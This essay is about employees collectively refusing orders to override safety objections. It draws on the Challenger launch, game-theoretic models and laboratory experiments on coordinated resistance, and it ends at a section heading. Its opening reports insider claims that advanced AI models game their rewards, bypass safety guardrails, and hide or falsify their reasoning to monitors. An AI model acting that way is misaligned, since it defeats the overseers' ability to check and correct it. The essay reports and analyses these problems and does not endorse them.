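# Collective refusal by employees asked to override safety objections, and how leaders respond to dissent

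## The situation and the terms needed to describe it

An override order is an instruction to proceed with a deployment despite a stated safety objection. Collective refusal means that several employees decline the same override order, each partly because the others do. The subject belongs to engineering ethics and labour relations, and also to game theory, because an employee who would refuse alongside others may not refuse alone. In late 2026 it became a practical question at the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

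*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, which have become difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model earns rewards by trial and error. More capable models get better at gaming the reward, bypassing safety guardrails if necessary. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Insiders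 are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited delays in the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason to use "deployment" for use inside a company as well as public release.

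Outsiders can check very little of this. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that Mills named none of the employees and gave no executive's answer to the charge about profits. Inc. Russia cautioned that nobody can independently assess how large the threat is, because the unreleased models are closed to outside researchers. It is also unclear how many of the staff share these fears. Mills had two dozen sources, some of whom work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the workforce or most of it. Above all, the objections and the commercial pressure are real, but the order to override the objections is so far hypothetical, since the employees described a fear about a decision still to come. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had said on 18 November that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed a model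 called GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to internal safety standards.

### Five things an objector can do

An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can object internally, by telling a manager or voting no in a review, but the work continues unless someone in charge changes course. She can sign a petition, which shows how many people object and usually names them. She can report the problem externally, to a regulator, a board of inquiry or, like Mills's sources, a journalist. She can resign, which withdraws all her labour and leaves the employer free to hire someone more willing. Or she can refuse the task and stay. Refusal is the only one of these options in which she withholds the specific work the order needs but keeps her job, so managers can still argue with her, give the task to someone else or dismiss her.

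Readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. A thousand signatures on a petition do not show how many of the signatories would stop work. The punishment for each may also differ. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 concerned their handling of sensitive information and whether that was the true reason for the dismissals, and nobody had refused a task.

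Delay can be hard to distinguish from refusal in practice. For example, an engineer who must sign off on a release might think the safety tests inadequate and leave the form in her queue for a week without giving a reason. Her delay has the effect of a refusal if the launch date slips, but no effect if her manager passes the form to a colleague on the second day. Her manager and colleagues may attribute the delay to overwork, which makes it less risky for her than open refusal but means her colleagues don't learn whether others would join them if they refused. It seems sensible to say that delay becomes refusal when she tells somebody she will not sign, although anyone using this rule to count refusals in a real company will miss the quiet ones. Even if ten engineers each delayed a form, this would be a collective refusal only if each did so partly because of the others' conduct.

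A petition that includes the sentence "we will not work on this" is another mixed case because it is both an objection and an announcement of a refusal that may not follow.

### The Challenger launch

The best-documented override of a safety objection happened on the night of 27 January 1986. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the solid-fuel boosters of NASA's space shuttle, had learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch was forecast to be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C). Its engineers worried that the O-rings, which seal the boosters' joints and harden in the cold, might close too slowly to hold back hot gas. In a teleconference with NASA, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, said that he could not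 recommend a launch either. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center answered that he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision. Two engineers kept arguing their case, Roger Boisjoly with photographs of soot from an earlier cold flight and Arnold Thompson with a sketch of the joint, until each saw that he wasn't persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster went back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart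 just over a minute after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, under William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The managers disputed some of that. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider. Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would not work, and he couldn't. The most senior officials involved in the launch decision never heard of the engineers' objection. William Lucas, Marshall's director, had heard that a concern had been raised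 and resolved, and he testified that he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

By the distinctions above, Boisjoly and Thompson objected internally and then stopped. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had had his say and that he accepted management's right to decide. He also had almost nothing to refuse, since the managers wrote the final chart and Kilminster signed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept urging the NASA officials beside him to delay, both during the break and after the call. Witnesses differed on whether anyone had asked him to sign the recommendation. Mulloy knew of no such request and thought it would have been unusual. Only people whose work is needed to carry out an order can refuse it. The refusal threshold, meaning the smallest number of refusers who could stop the deployment, was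 probably one that night, if Hardy meant what he said about the contractor's advice. The person who could have refused was Kilminster, but he was among the managers who had changed their minds.

Whether Thiokol punished the engineers afterwards is less clear than the popular version of the story suggests. McDonald and Boisjoly testified in May that the company had moved them to posts without direct dealings with NASA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. "I was not demoted," McDonald said, though the company had taken his people away and given him what he considered a more menial job. Thiokol called the changes part of a reorganization. Rogers called them punishment, and the Los Angeles Times editorial *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* agreed with him. More than 30 Democratic senators protested, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation.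 The company's chairman, Charles Locke, had weakened its case by telling a reporter that things would be different once the Commission finished, because Thiokol paid people to work and "not to wander around the country gossiping with people", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly described isolation and a hostile work environment while the company worked on the redesign.

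Targeted retaliation is harm done to a particular person because he or she dissented. It excludes measures that affect everyone and measures taken for another reason. Thiokol claimed it had another reason for the reassignments, and Locke's remark makes that claim hard to accept but doesn't quite disprove it. The reassignments came after the two men had testified. In a version of his account at the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled that company lawyers had advised the witnesses to answer only yes or no, and that he, Thompson and McDonald ignored the advice. If the reassignments were retaliation, they look like retaliation for talking to outsiders, so they are weak evidence of how Thiokol would have treated an engineer who objected and then kept quiet in public.

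### Objections can be wrong

Boisjoly's evidence looks stronger in hindsight than it did before the launch. When someone on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees, which did not fit a simple explanation based on cold. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, later suggested to him that he could not have proved the seals would fail, since five of them had held. Boisjoly agreed. He was right to object, in the sense that those who wanted to fly should have had the burden of proof, but a reasonable manager could have heard the same presentation and thought the evidence weak. The case is famous because the shuttle was lost. Overrides that end well do not get the same scrutiny, so nobody knows how often the objectors in such disputes are mistaken.

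In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed why organisations abandon AI systems and listed resistance from employees among the reasons. They treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself, because it can prevent a system that does not work or should not exist, but can also end a well-designed one that would have helped people. At OpenAI and Anthropic, some insiders consider the control problem fixable, while others want all new training to stop. They cannot both be right about how much danger there is. Making collective refusal easier will also make mistaken refusals easier.

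### Payoffs, equilibria and signals

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one person, counting whatever that person cares about, whether salary, conscience or the safety of strangers. Suppose that two engineers can each approve a release and that the manager needs only one approval, so that the release stops only if both refuse. An engineer who signs gets 0, whatever her colleague does. If both refuse, each gets 2, because the release stops. An engineer who refuses alone gets −3, because the system ships anyway and she has to face the manager. (The numbers are made up.)

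An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by switching alone. Leaving aside choices made at random, this game has two equilibria, one in which both engineers sign and one in which both refuse. An engineer who switches alone falls from 0 to −3 in the first and from 2 to 0 in the second. Both engineers prefer the second, but they can get stuck in the first because each expects the other to sign.

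If an engineer thinks her colleague will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) to her, or 5*p* − 3. Signing is worth 0, so refusing is better for her only when *p* is above 0.6.

A non-binding signal, which economists call cheap talk, is a statement of intended action that has no direct effect on payoffs and that nothing enforces. A colleague who says "I intend to refuse" leaves every payoff in the example unchanged and can sign an hour later without penalty. The statement can affect the listener's decision only through *p*. If it raises her estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, she switches from signing to refusing, but it has no effect if she doesn't believe it.

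People tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether such signals increase joint refusal. An experimenter can test this by letting some groups exchange messages, keeping others silent, and comparing how often each kind of group refuses together. Economists have done this with the collective resistance game, in which a leader may try to take money from two responders and fails only if both pay to challenge. The second question is whether leaders single out visible dissenters, meaning specific employees whom they know to have objected or to intend to refuse. Answering it requires comparing known dissenters with similar colleagues who kept quiet, which can't be done from the Thiokol story. No known experiment has tested either question on the staff of an AI company, so the evidence has to come from other people and situations.

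The two questions are separate, but the answer to one affects the other. A message that reassures a colleague may also reach the manager, which can turn the −3 for refusing alone into −5 or −10. At −10, an engineer in the example needs to be more than 83 per cent sure that her colleague will also refuse before she refuses. Signals could work well among the people who send them even in a company where hardly anyone dares to send one.

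## Why one person's refusal depends on what colleagues will do

The two engineers in the last example want the same outcome, and would sign only if they doubted each other. A manager can make it much harder for them to refuse together by giving one of them a reason to want the release. Governments use the same tactic. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest. Citizens can make it so by resisting together, but this is difficult when an abuse hurts only some of them.

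### The collective resistance game

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, the economists Cason and Mui (2012) assigned payoffs to Weingast's model so that students could play it for money. A leader moves first and takes from both responders, one of them or neither. The responders see the leader's choice and then simultaneously decide whether to challenge it or acquiesce.

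If nothing happens, the leader gets 6 and each responder gets 8. A successful transgression takes 6 from each victim, but half is lost, so the leader gains only 3 per victim. Under divide-and-conquer, the leader takes from one responder (the victim) and passes 1 of the 3 to the other (the beneficiary). Challenging always reduces the challenger's payoff by 1, and the transgression fails only if both responders challenge. The table lists the payoffs to the leader, responder A and responder B, in that order.

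| Leader's choice | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, pays A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the leader takes from both. If A acquiesces, she gets 2 whatever B does. If she challenges, she gets 7 when B joins her and 1 when B doesn't. If B challenges with probability *p*, A gets 1 + 6*p* on average from challenging, so she should challenge if *p* is above one-sixth. As with the two engineers, there are two equilibria, one where both challenge and one where neither does. Economists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

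If the leader instead takes from A and pays B, A's payoffs are the same as before, but B gets 9 by acquiescing, 8 by challenging alone and 7 by challenging with A. A self-interested B therefore acquiesces whatever A does. Knowing this, A sets *p* to zero and acquiesces too, so the leader has bought off all resistance for 1 unit. The responders get 11 between them instead of the 14 they could have had. A would willingly pay B 3 to join her, but the game doesn't allow this.

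The leader gets 8 from divide-and-conquer and 6 from leaving everyone alone, so leaving everyone alone is never an equilibrium among self-interested people who play once. Setting aside random choices, the whole game has three equilibria, in which the leader takes from both A and B and expects no joint challenge, takes only from A, or takes only from B. Non-binding signals should not change how often leaders transgress, because a beneficiary who promises to challenge would do better to break the promise, and the victim knows this.

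That prediction assumes that everyone cares only about money. Cason and Mui also consider responders with social preferences, who disapprove of the transgression and are less satisfied the more the leader gets. Suppose, for example, that a beneficiary with these preferences subtracts half a unit for every unit the leader ends up with. Acquiescing is then worth 9 − 4 = 5 to her, challenging alone is worth 8 − 4 = 4, and challenging with the victim is worth 7. She now faces a stag hunt as well, and will challenge if she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the victim will too.

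The victim doesn't know which kind of beneficiary she is facing, and a message can help. A responder who plans to acquiesce gets the same payoff whatever the other responder does, so she gains nothing by pretending that she will challenge. In a larger team she might gain from pretending, as the next example will show.

Weingast explained joint resistance by repetition rather than by messages or social preferences. If the same people play indefinitely, each responder can threaten never to support the other again if the other ever fails to challenge. A beneficiary who acquiesces then gets 9 in this round and 2 in every later round, because the leader can take from both without resistance. If she challenges, she gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, because the leader gives up. Challenging loses her 2 now and gains her 6 in every later round, which is worth it if she values money in the next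 round at more than a quarter of its value now. Leaders can also make threats in a repeated game.

### Five people and a launch

In the collective resistance game, neither responder can leave the refusing to the other, because both have to challenge. Most teams don't need everyone to refuse. Suppose that five people work on a launch and three refusals would stop it. An engineer on the team thinks that each of her four colleagues will refuse with probability *q*, independently of the others. Her own refusal decides the outcome only if exactly two of them refuse. If fewer do, the launch goes ahead anyway, and if more do, it stops without her. Four colleagues form six possible pairs, and the probability that a given pair refuses while the other two sign is *q*²(1 − *q*)², so her refusal is decisive with probability 6*q*²(1 − *q*)².

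This comes to about 0.15 when *q* is 0.2, 0.375 when *q* is 0.5, and 0.15 again when *q* is 0.8. If the harm to her from refusing is a quarter of the value she places on stopping the launch, she should refuse only when *q* is between about 0.29 and 0.71, which includes only the middle of these three values. When *q* is 0.2, she expects the refusal to fail even if she joins. When it is 0.8, she expects her colleagues to succeed without her and is tempted to leave it to them, which economists call free-riding.

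If it takes three refusals from a team of five to stop a launch, and each refuser faces a fixed penalty, a refusal by all five isn't an equilibrium. Any one of them could sign, avoid the penalty and still see the launch stopped. The same is true of four. Exactly three refusers is an equilibrium, since each is needed, and so is no refusers. But there are ten possible trios, and the payoffs don't determine which one will refuse, so the team could end up with only two refusers because the other three each thought somebody else would do it. Even if everyone already agrees that the launch should stop, messages could help by settling who will refuse.

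The penalty for refusing probably shrinks as more engineers refuse. A manager who can easily dismiss one engineer may find it awkward to dismiss three, and may be unable to dismiss five. The results depend on how this effect is modeled, so the table compares the chance that the engineer's refusal is decisive with her expected penalty under three assumptions. All figures are fractions of the value she places on stopping the launch, so she should refuse whenever the expected penalty is below the number in the second column.

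| *q* | Chance of being decisive | Fixed cost of 0.25 | Cost of 0.5, shared equally among refusers | Cost of 0.5, only if the launch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

If the refusers share the punishment, the engineer refuses at *q* = 0.8 after all, but she goes back to free-riding at 0.9. If managers punish refusers only when the launch goes ahead, she refuses at every value of *q* between one-third and certainty. Her position then resembles the stag hunt, because more confidence in her colleagues can only make her more willing to refuse.

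Protesting also becomes less risky for each person as more people join. In Leduc's (2026) dynamic model, activists decide one after another whether to join a movement, and punishment stops deterring them once the movement is large enough. The government prefers to hold back while the threat of repression still works, but if it can't see clearly who is taking part, it may wait too long and lose control. Managers with a poor idea of how many staff object might make the same mistake.

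Suppose the engineer hears that several colleagues intend to refuse. If the news raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.5, it should make her more willing to refuse under all three assumptions. If it raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, she should still refuse if she stands to lose less as more people refuse, but free-ride on her colleagues' refusal if she stands to lose the same amount however many join. Good news about colleagues may therefore not always encourage people to refuse, and field experiments on protest have tested this directly.

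Free-riding also gives people a reason to lie. An engineer who plans to sign would still like three of her colleagues to refuse, so she benefits if she says she will refuse and this persuades one of them to do so. Her colleagues might anticipate this and discount what she says.

The formula assumes that the four colleagues decide independently, but people who read the same test results and spend time together will tend to refuse together or sign together. At *q* = 0.5, this makes an exact split less likely, so the engineer is less likely to be decisive. The formula also leaves out reasons to refuse other than changing the outcome. An engineer who could not live with having signed may refuse at any value of *q*.

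### Thresholds

People on a real team differ in how much support they need before they will act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. At that point, joining starts to do her more good than harm. (The refusal threshold is a property of the launch, not of a person.) Strikes were among Granovetter's examples. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

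His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, even though the crowd is almost identical.

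If *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose thresholds are *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. If one engineer refuses and four sign, the four may be content with the launch, or each may have been waiting for one more person to refuse.

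Suppose the members of a five-person team will refuse only if at least 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 colleagues, respectively, also refuse. Only the first person refuses, so a launch that three refusals would stop goes ahead. If the two people with thresholds of 2 refused at the same moment, each would have two colleagues refusing with her, and the remaining two would follow. They are stuck only because neither will refuse before the other. If each says "I intend to refuse" and believes the other, both can refuse without anyone having changed her mind about the launch.

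Employees might not believe each other's promises to refuse. In Granovetter's model, people respond to what they see others do, and a promise is weaker evidence than an action. The simple version of the model also assumes that people never drop out once they have joined, so it doesn't account for an engineer who sees three refusals and decides that a fourth is unnecessary.

### Hidden preferences

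Colleagues may also misjudge one another because people hide what they think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguished a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the preference she expresses in public. He called the gap between them preference falsification. In his model, people weigh what they would gain or lose by publicly holding a view against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. As the opposition grows, supporting it publicly becomes more rewarding, and people switch sides, starting with those who most dislike the status quo. A widely hated government can therefore look secure until a small event sets off a rush to join the opposition.

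Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions that look inevitable in hindsight surprised everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Surprises like these fit Kuran's theory, but a quick change in people's real opinions would also produce them, and it is hard to tell afterwards which explanation is right.

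The theory fits some features of a workplace well. When Reinartz asked for objections to the Challenger launch, the silence that followed gave him no evidence of what Thiokol's engineers believed. A quiet review meeting at an AI company is equally ambiguous, because people may be afraid to object or may think the release is fine. Kuran also gave more weight to the views of influential people, such as a lieutenant stationed in the capital. The head of a safety team who says openly that she won't approve a release probably changes more minds than a new hire who says the same.

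Unlike the five-person example, his account of motives leaves the outcome out of people's calculations, because he thought one person in a whole society has a negligible effect on it. This is reasonable for an engineer among several thousand deciding whether to sign a petition, but much less so for one of five people whose approval a launch needs.

In Kuran's model, people are rewarded or punished for the opinions they express, whether or not they act on them. An employee who says "I intend to refuse" could therefore be punished if managers hear her, even though the statement is non-binding.

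### Officials who are told to break the law

Weingast's citizens resist to protect themselves, but an engineer ordered to override a safety objection is more like a soldier or police officer who must decide whether to harm somebody else. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models a ruler who chooses a policy and many administrators who choose how much effort to put into carrying it out. An administrator can therefore hold back effort without openly refusing.

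Administrators who carry out an illegal policy risk punishment if the ruler loses power, and the harder each one works, the greater her own risk. But the ruler is more likely to keep power if they all work hard. An administrator who expects her colleagues to work hard therefore thinks punishment unlikely and works hard herself. If she expects them to hold back, she has reason to fear punishment and holds back too, so either pattern can sustain itself.

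Dragu and Polborn give an example with illustrative numbers in which administrators put effort of 2 into a legal policy, but have two stable levels of effort for an illegal one, 1.876 and 0.592. If the ruler expects the high level, he obeys the law only when the legal limit is within about 0.12 of his preferred policy; if he expects the low level, he obeys it when the limit is within about 1.41. In this example, the administrators' expectations about one another therefore restrain him far more than the threat of punishment does by itself.

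Laws that everyone knows can help administrators coordinate on putting little effort into an illegal order, because each can see that the order is illegal and knows that her colleagues can see it too. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* contains a similar model, in which agents ordered to repress dissent disobey if they expect others to disobey.

A published safety policy might also give an AI company's staff shared expectations about whether colleagues will refuse an order, if they know its terms and can tell when an order breaks them. But in Dragu and Polborn's model, shared expectations aren't enough, because everyone works as hard on an illegal policy as on a legal one unless there is some prospect of later punishment. Staff who carry out an override order may not be breaking any law, and may have little to fear if the release goes badly. Their reluctance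 would then have to come from something else, such as conscience or concern for their professional reputation.

### How a deployment differs from the game

The biggest difference is who gets hurt. In the game the leader takes the responders' own money, and a victim gains 5 from a successful joint challenge. The harm from an unsafe AI system would fall largely on people outside the company, while employees who own shares might profit from the release. Financially these employees are all beneficiaries, and the victims take no part in the decision. An employee who cares only about her own income therefore has a strong reason not to refuse. An engineer who believes that the release endangers thousands of people could be more willing to refuse, since she might care more about stopping it than about her salary. Her motive may still differ from that of Cason and Mui's responders with social preferences,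 who resent the leader's gain, because a person can care about strangers without resenting her employer.

Everyone in the game also knows that a transgression has happened and what it costs. In a deployment dispute, the harm is only predicted, and competent people disagree about it. An engineer has to judge whether the system is dangerous, whether her colleagues think so, and whether they think that she thinks so. Managers also usually have a recognised right to make the decision, as Boisjoly accepted at Thiokol, whereas the leader in the game is simply taking money. The uncertainty and the managers' authority both make refusal less likely. They may also make signals more influential, because colleagues who hear "I intend to refuse" can treat it as evidence about the danger as well as about the speaker's plans. That is useful if the speaker has studied the test results, but harmful if a mistaken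 alarm spreads among people who each assume that the others have checked.

A lone challenger in the game loses only 1, so a victim needs to be only one-sixth sure that the other responder will also challenge. An employee dismissed for refusing could easily lose as much as she would gain if the refusal succeeded, and she would then have to be more than half sure that her colleagues would join her. An engineer with several job offers may have less to lose than most employees.

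A successful challenge is also more final in the game than at work. A leader who meets a joint challenge gets 0, which is 6 less than if he had left everyone alone, whereas a manager whose staff refuse can ask again a few days later, perhaps offering a bonus. Refusing is therefore worth less at work, except where a few days' delay is enough to finish a test or fix a fault.

Responders in Cason and Mui's experiment exchanged messages privately, and the leader knew only that they could communicate. Many employers, by contrast, can read staff email. Cason and Mui pointed out that leaders have a reason to make subordinates' communication observable, since they can then target the people who plan to resist. Employees will therefore probably signal their intentions less often than the responders did in the laboratory, and those who would refuse may never learn of each other.

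Finally, two challengers are enough in the game and nobody can replace them. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found the same rates of resistance when groups rather than individuals made every decision, but this doesn't tell us what happens when the number needed is larger or unknown. Suppose the manager of the five-person team can replace one refuser, so that stopping the launch takes four refusals instead of three. The engineer is then decisive if exactly three of her colleagues refuse, which has probability 4*q*³(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.2 her chance of being decisive falls from 0.15 to 0.03, and at *q* = 0.5 it falls from 0.375 to 0.25. At *q* = 0.8 it rises from 0.15 to 0.41, because her colleagues are less likely to reach the threshold without her. Replacement therefore discourages refusal when she expects few colleagues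 to refuse, but can reduce free-riding when she expects many to. If the manager can replace the whole team before the launch date, no number of refusals will stop it, and an engineer's only remaining reason to refuse is that she doesn't want to take part.

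## Whether non-binding signals raise joint refusal in the laboratory

If everyone in the collective resistance game cares only about money, non-binding signals should have no effect, because a beneficiary who promises to challenge the leader earns more by breaking her promise. But if some beneficiaries have social preferences and would rather see the leader fail, the victim can learn from a message which type of beneficiary she is facing.

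### How an unenforced message can be informative

In the appendix to their 2012 paper, Cason and Mui analyze what happens when beneficiaries are of mixed types. Each responder either cares only about her own income (the standard type) or has social preferences, and only she knows which. In the simplest version of their formula, a responder with social preferences subtracts *w* units for each unit a transgressing leader gets. If she is a beneficiary, she prefers a joint challenge to acquiescing when *w* is more than a quarter.

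A victim will resist if the chance that the beneficiary will also resist is greater than one in six. Joint resistance and mutual acquiescence can therefore both be equilibria when more than a sixth of beneficiaries have strong enough social preferences to resist.

After the leader moves, each responder now sends one private message to the other, either "challenge" or "acquiesce". In an informative equilibrium, all victims and the beneficiaries with social preferences announce "challenge", while standard beneficiaries announce "acquiesce". The victim then challenges only if both responders have announced "challenge". A beneficiary with social preferences tells the truth because this gets her the joint challenge she wants, and a standard beneficiary has nothing to gain by lying. Both types of victim send the same message, so the beneficiary can't learn the victim's type from it, and the outcome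 depends on the beneficiary's message.

A standard beneficiary has nothing to lose by lying either. If many beneficiaries promised to challenge because they were embarrassed to admit they wouldn't, victims would lose a unit each time they believed one of them and would soon stop listening. An employee who wants to look principled to her colleagues faces the same temptation. The model also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which everyone ignores the messages and so nobody has a reason to make them meaningful. The theory therefore allows signals to work but doesn't predict whether they will.

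Sending a message may also affect what the sender does. Face-to-face talk makes people more cooperative, and He, Offerman and van de Ven distinguished three possible reasons: it may bring people socially closer, let them judge how cooperative the other person is, and let them make promises that some of them don't want to break. Cason and Mui's model includes only the second. But an engineer who has told a friend that she will refuse may find it harder to sign afterwards, even though nobody enforces what she said.

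Messages have often helped players coordinate when both want the same outcome. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) report that people in ordinary stag hunts struggle to reach the better equilibrium without messages but regularly reach it when each must first send a free one. Divide-and-conquer is a harder test because the beneficiary may not want to coordinate at all.

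### An experiment with strangers

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, ran that test with students at Monash University in Australia and Purdue University in the United States. Two of their treatments, which they used again in the 2012 paper, had 72 students each. The students played 50 rounds in sessions of nine. Before each round, the software randomly formed new groups of three so that nobody could build an understanding with a particular partner. Each student kept the same role, leader or responder, throughout.

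The instructions avoided mentioning leaders, victims or resistance. The leader, called "Person 1", chose an "earnings square" labelled A, B, C or D, and then the two responders, "Persons 2 and 3", each chose X or Y. In one treatment the responders could not communicate. In a second, each responder saw the leader's choice and sent the other responder a message saying whether they intended to choose X or Y, and then both made their actual choices. The leader could not read these messages. In further treatments, the responders sent their messages before the leader's decision, or the leader could read them.

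Leaders left both responders alone in 7 per cent of rounds when the responders could not communicate, and in 25 to 37 per cent when they could, depending on when messages were sent. The 25 per cent figure is probably for the treatment in which responders sent messages after the leader's move, since the 2012 paper gives a transgression rate of 75.3 per cent for that treatment. When leaders could read the messages, responders sent different ones, and leaders used them to choose their victims.

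These percentages measure how far leaders were deterred. The responders' behaviour changed less. From the 21st round onwards, they jointly defeated 7.1 per cent of divide-and-conquer attempts without messages and 14.8 per cent with them, so more than five in six attempts succeeded even with messages.

The evidence for the doubling of joint resistance is also weaker than the evidence for deterrence. Joint resistance ranged from zero to 23.7 per cent across sessions without messages, and from 1.2 to 43.1 per cent across sessions with them. The rank test that Cason and Mui use for their other comparisons gives a one-tailed *p*-value of about 0.1 when applied to these sixteen session rates, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The fall in transgression is significant at the 5 per cent level on the same test.

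It is a little odd that so many leaders held back, because most of them gave up money by doing so. A leader earns 6 if he leaves everyone alone. If he tries divide-and-conquer, he earns 8 if it works and 0 if both responders challenge, so trying it earns more on average as long as joint resistance stays below 25 per cent. At 14.8 per cent, it earns about 6.8 on average, and joint resistance exceeded 25 per cent in only one of the eight sessions with messages. Perhaps the leaders who held back disliked the gamble or overestimated how likely the responders were to resist together. Managers might likewise hesitate to give an override order when they know that their staff can talk privately, even if the staff would rarely act together.

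Rigdon and Smith's 2010 working paper, *The Role of Solidarity and Reputation Building in Coordinating Collective Resistance*, replicated the finding that communication reduces transgression by leaders. It also added treatments that, according to Cason and Mui, gave further evidence of social preferences. The replication makes it less likely that the original drop in transgression was a fluke, but it is again a result about deterrence.

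### Groups that stay together

Colleagues deal with one another more than once. For the 2012 paper, Cason and Mui recruited another 324 students and kept their groups together for eight rounds, for 50 rounds, or until the experimenter rolled an 8 on an eight-sided die, which took eight rounds on average. Half the students in each arrangement could send messages, with the same choice of X or Y as before.

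The table gives averages across sessions from round 21 onwards. The top row is for the strangers from the earlier experiment. Joint resistance is measured as a share of divide-and-conquer attempts, and transgression as a share of all rounds.

| How long groups lasted | Joint resistance without messages | Joint resistance with messages | Transgression without messages | Transgression with messages |
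|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Random length | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Fifty rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

In every row, joint resistance was higher and transgression lower when responders could send messages, as expected. The rise in joint resistance is statistically significant for the eight-round groups and those of random length. The average for the 50-round groups is less reliable because joint resistance was 88.9 per cent in one of the six sessions with messages and averaged only 9.1 per cent in the other five, which is below the average without messages. Transgression fell by between 17 and 35 percentage points, and the fall is statistically significant except in the eight-round groups, where it is marginally significant. Leaders still took from someone in 44 to 75 per cent of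 rounds when responders could communicate.

Joint resistance in later rounds probably understates the effect of messages in the groups that stayed together. Leaders who met a joint challenge often gave up, which removed the most determined pairs of responders from the count, while leaders whose responders had stopped resisting kept taking. This bias does not affect the first round of a new group, in which messages raised joint resistance from 25.0 to 80.6 per cent in the 50-round groups and from 22.5 to 32.8 per cent in the eight-round groups. Only 18 groups played each version of the 50-round game, so the increase there could easily be smaller in a bigger sample. The increase in the eight-round groups falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

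Responders who stayed together could also judge a partner by what she had done in the previous round. When Cason and Mui included both messages and past behaviour in one statistical model, the current round's messages predicted resistance better. A challenge in an earlier round may mean that the partner is willing to resist again or that she tried once and has had enough, whereas a message refers to the current decision.

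### Whose message matters

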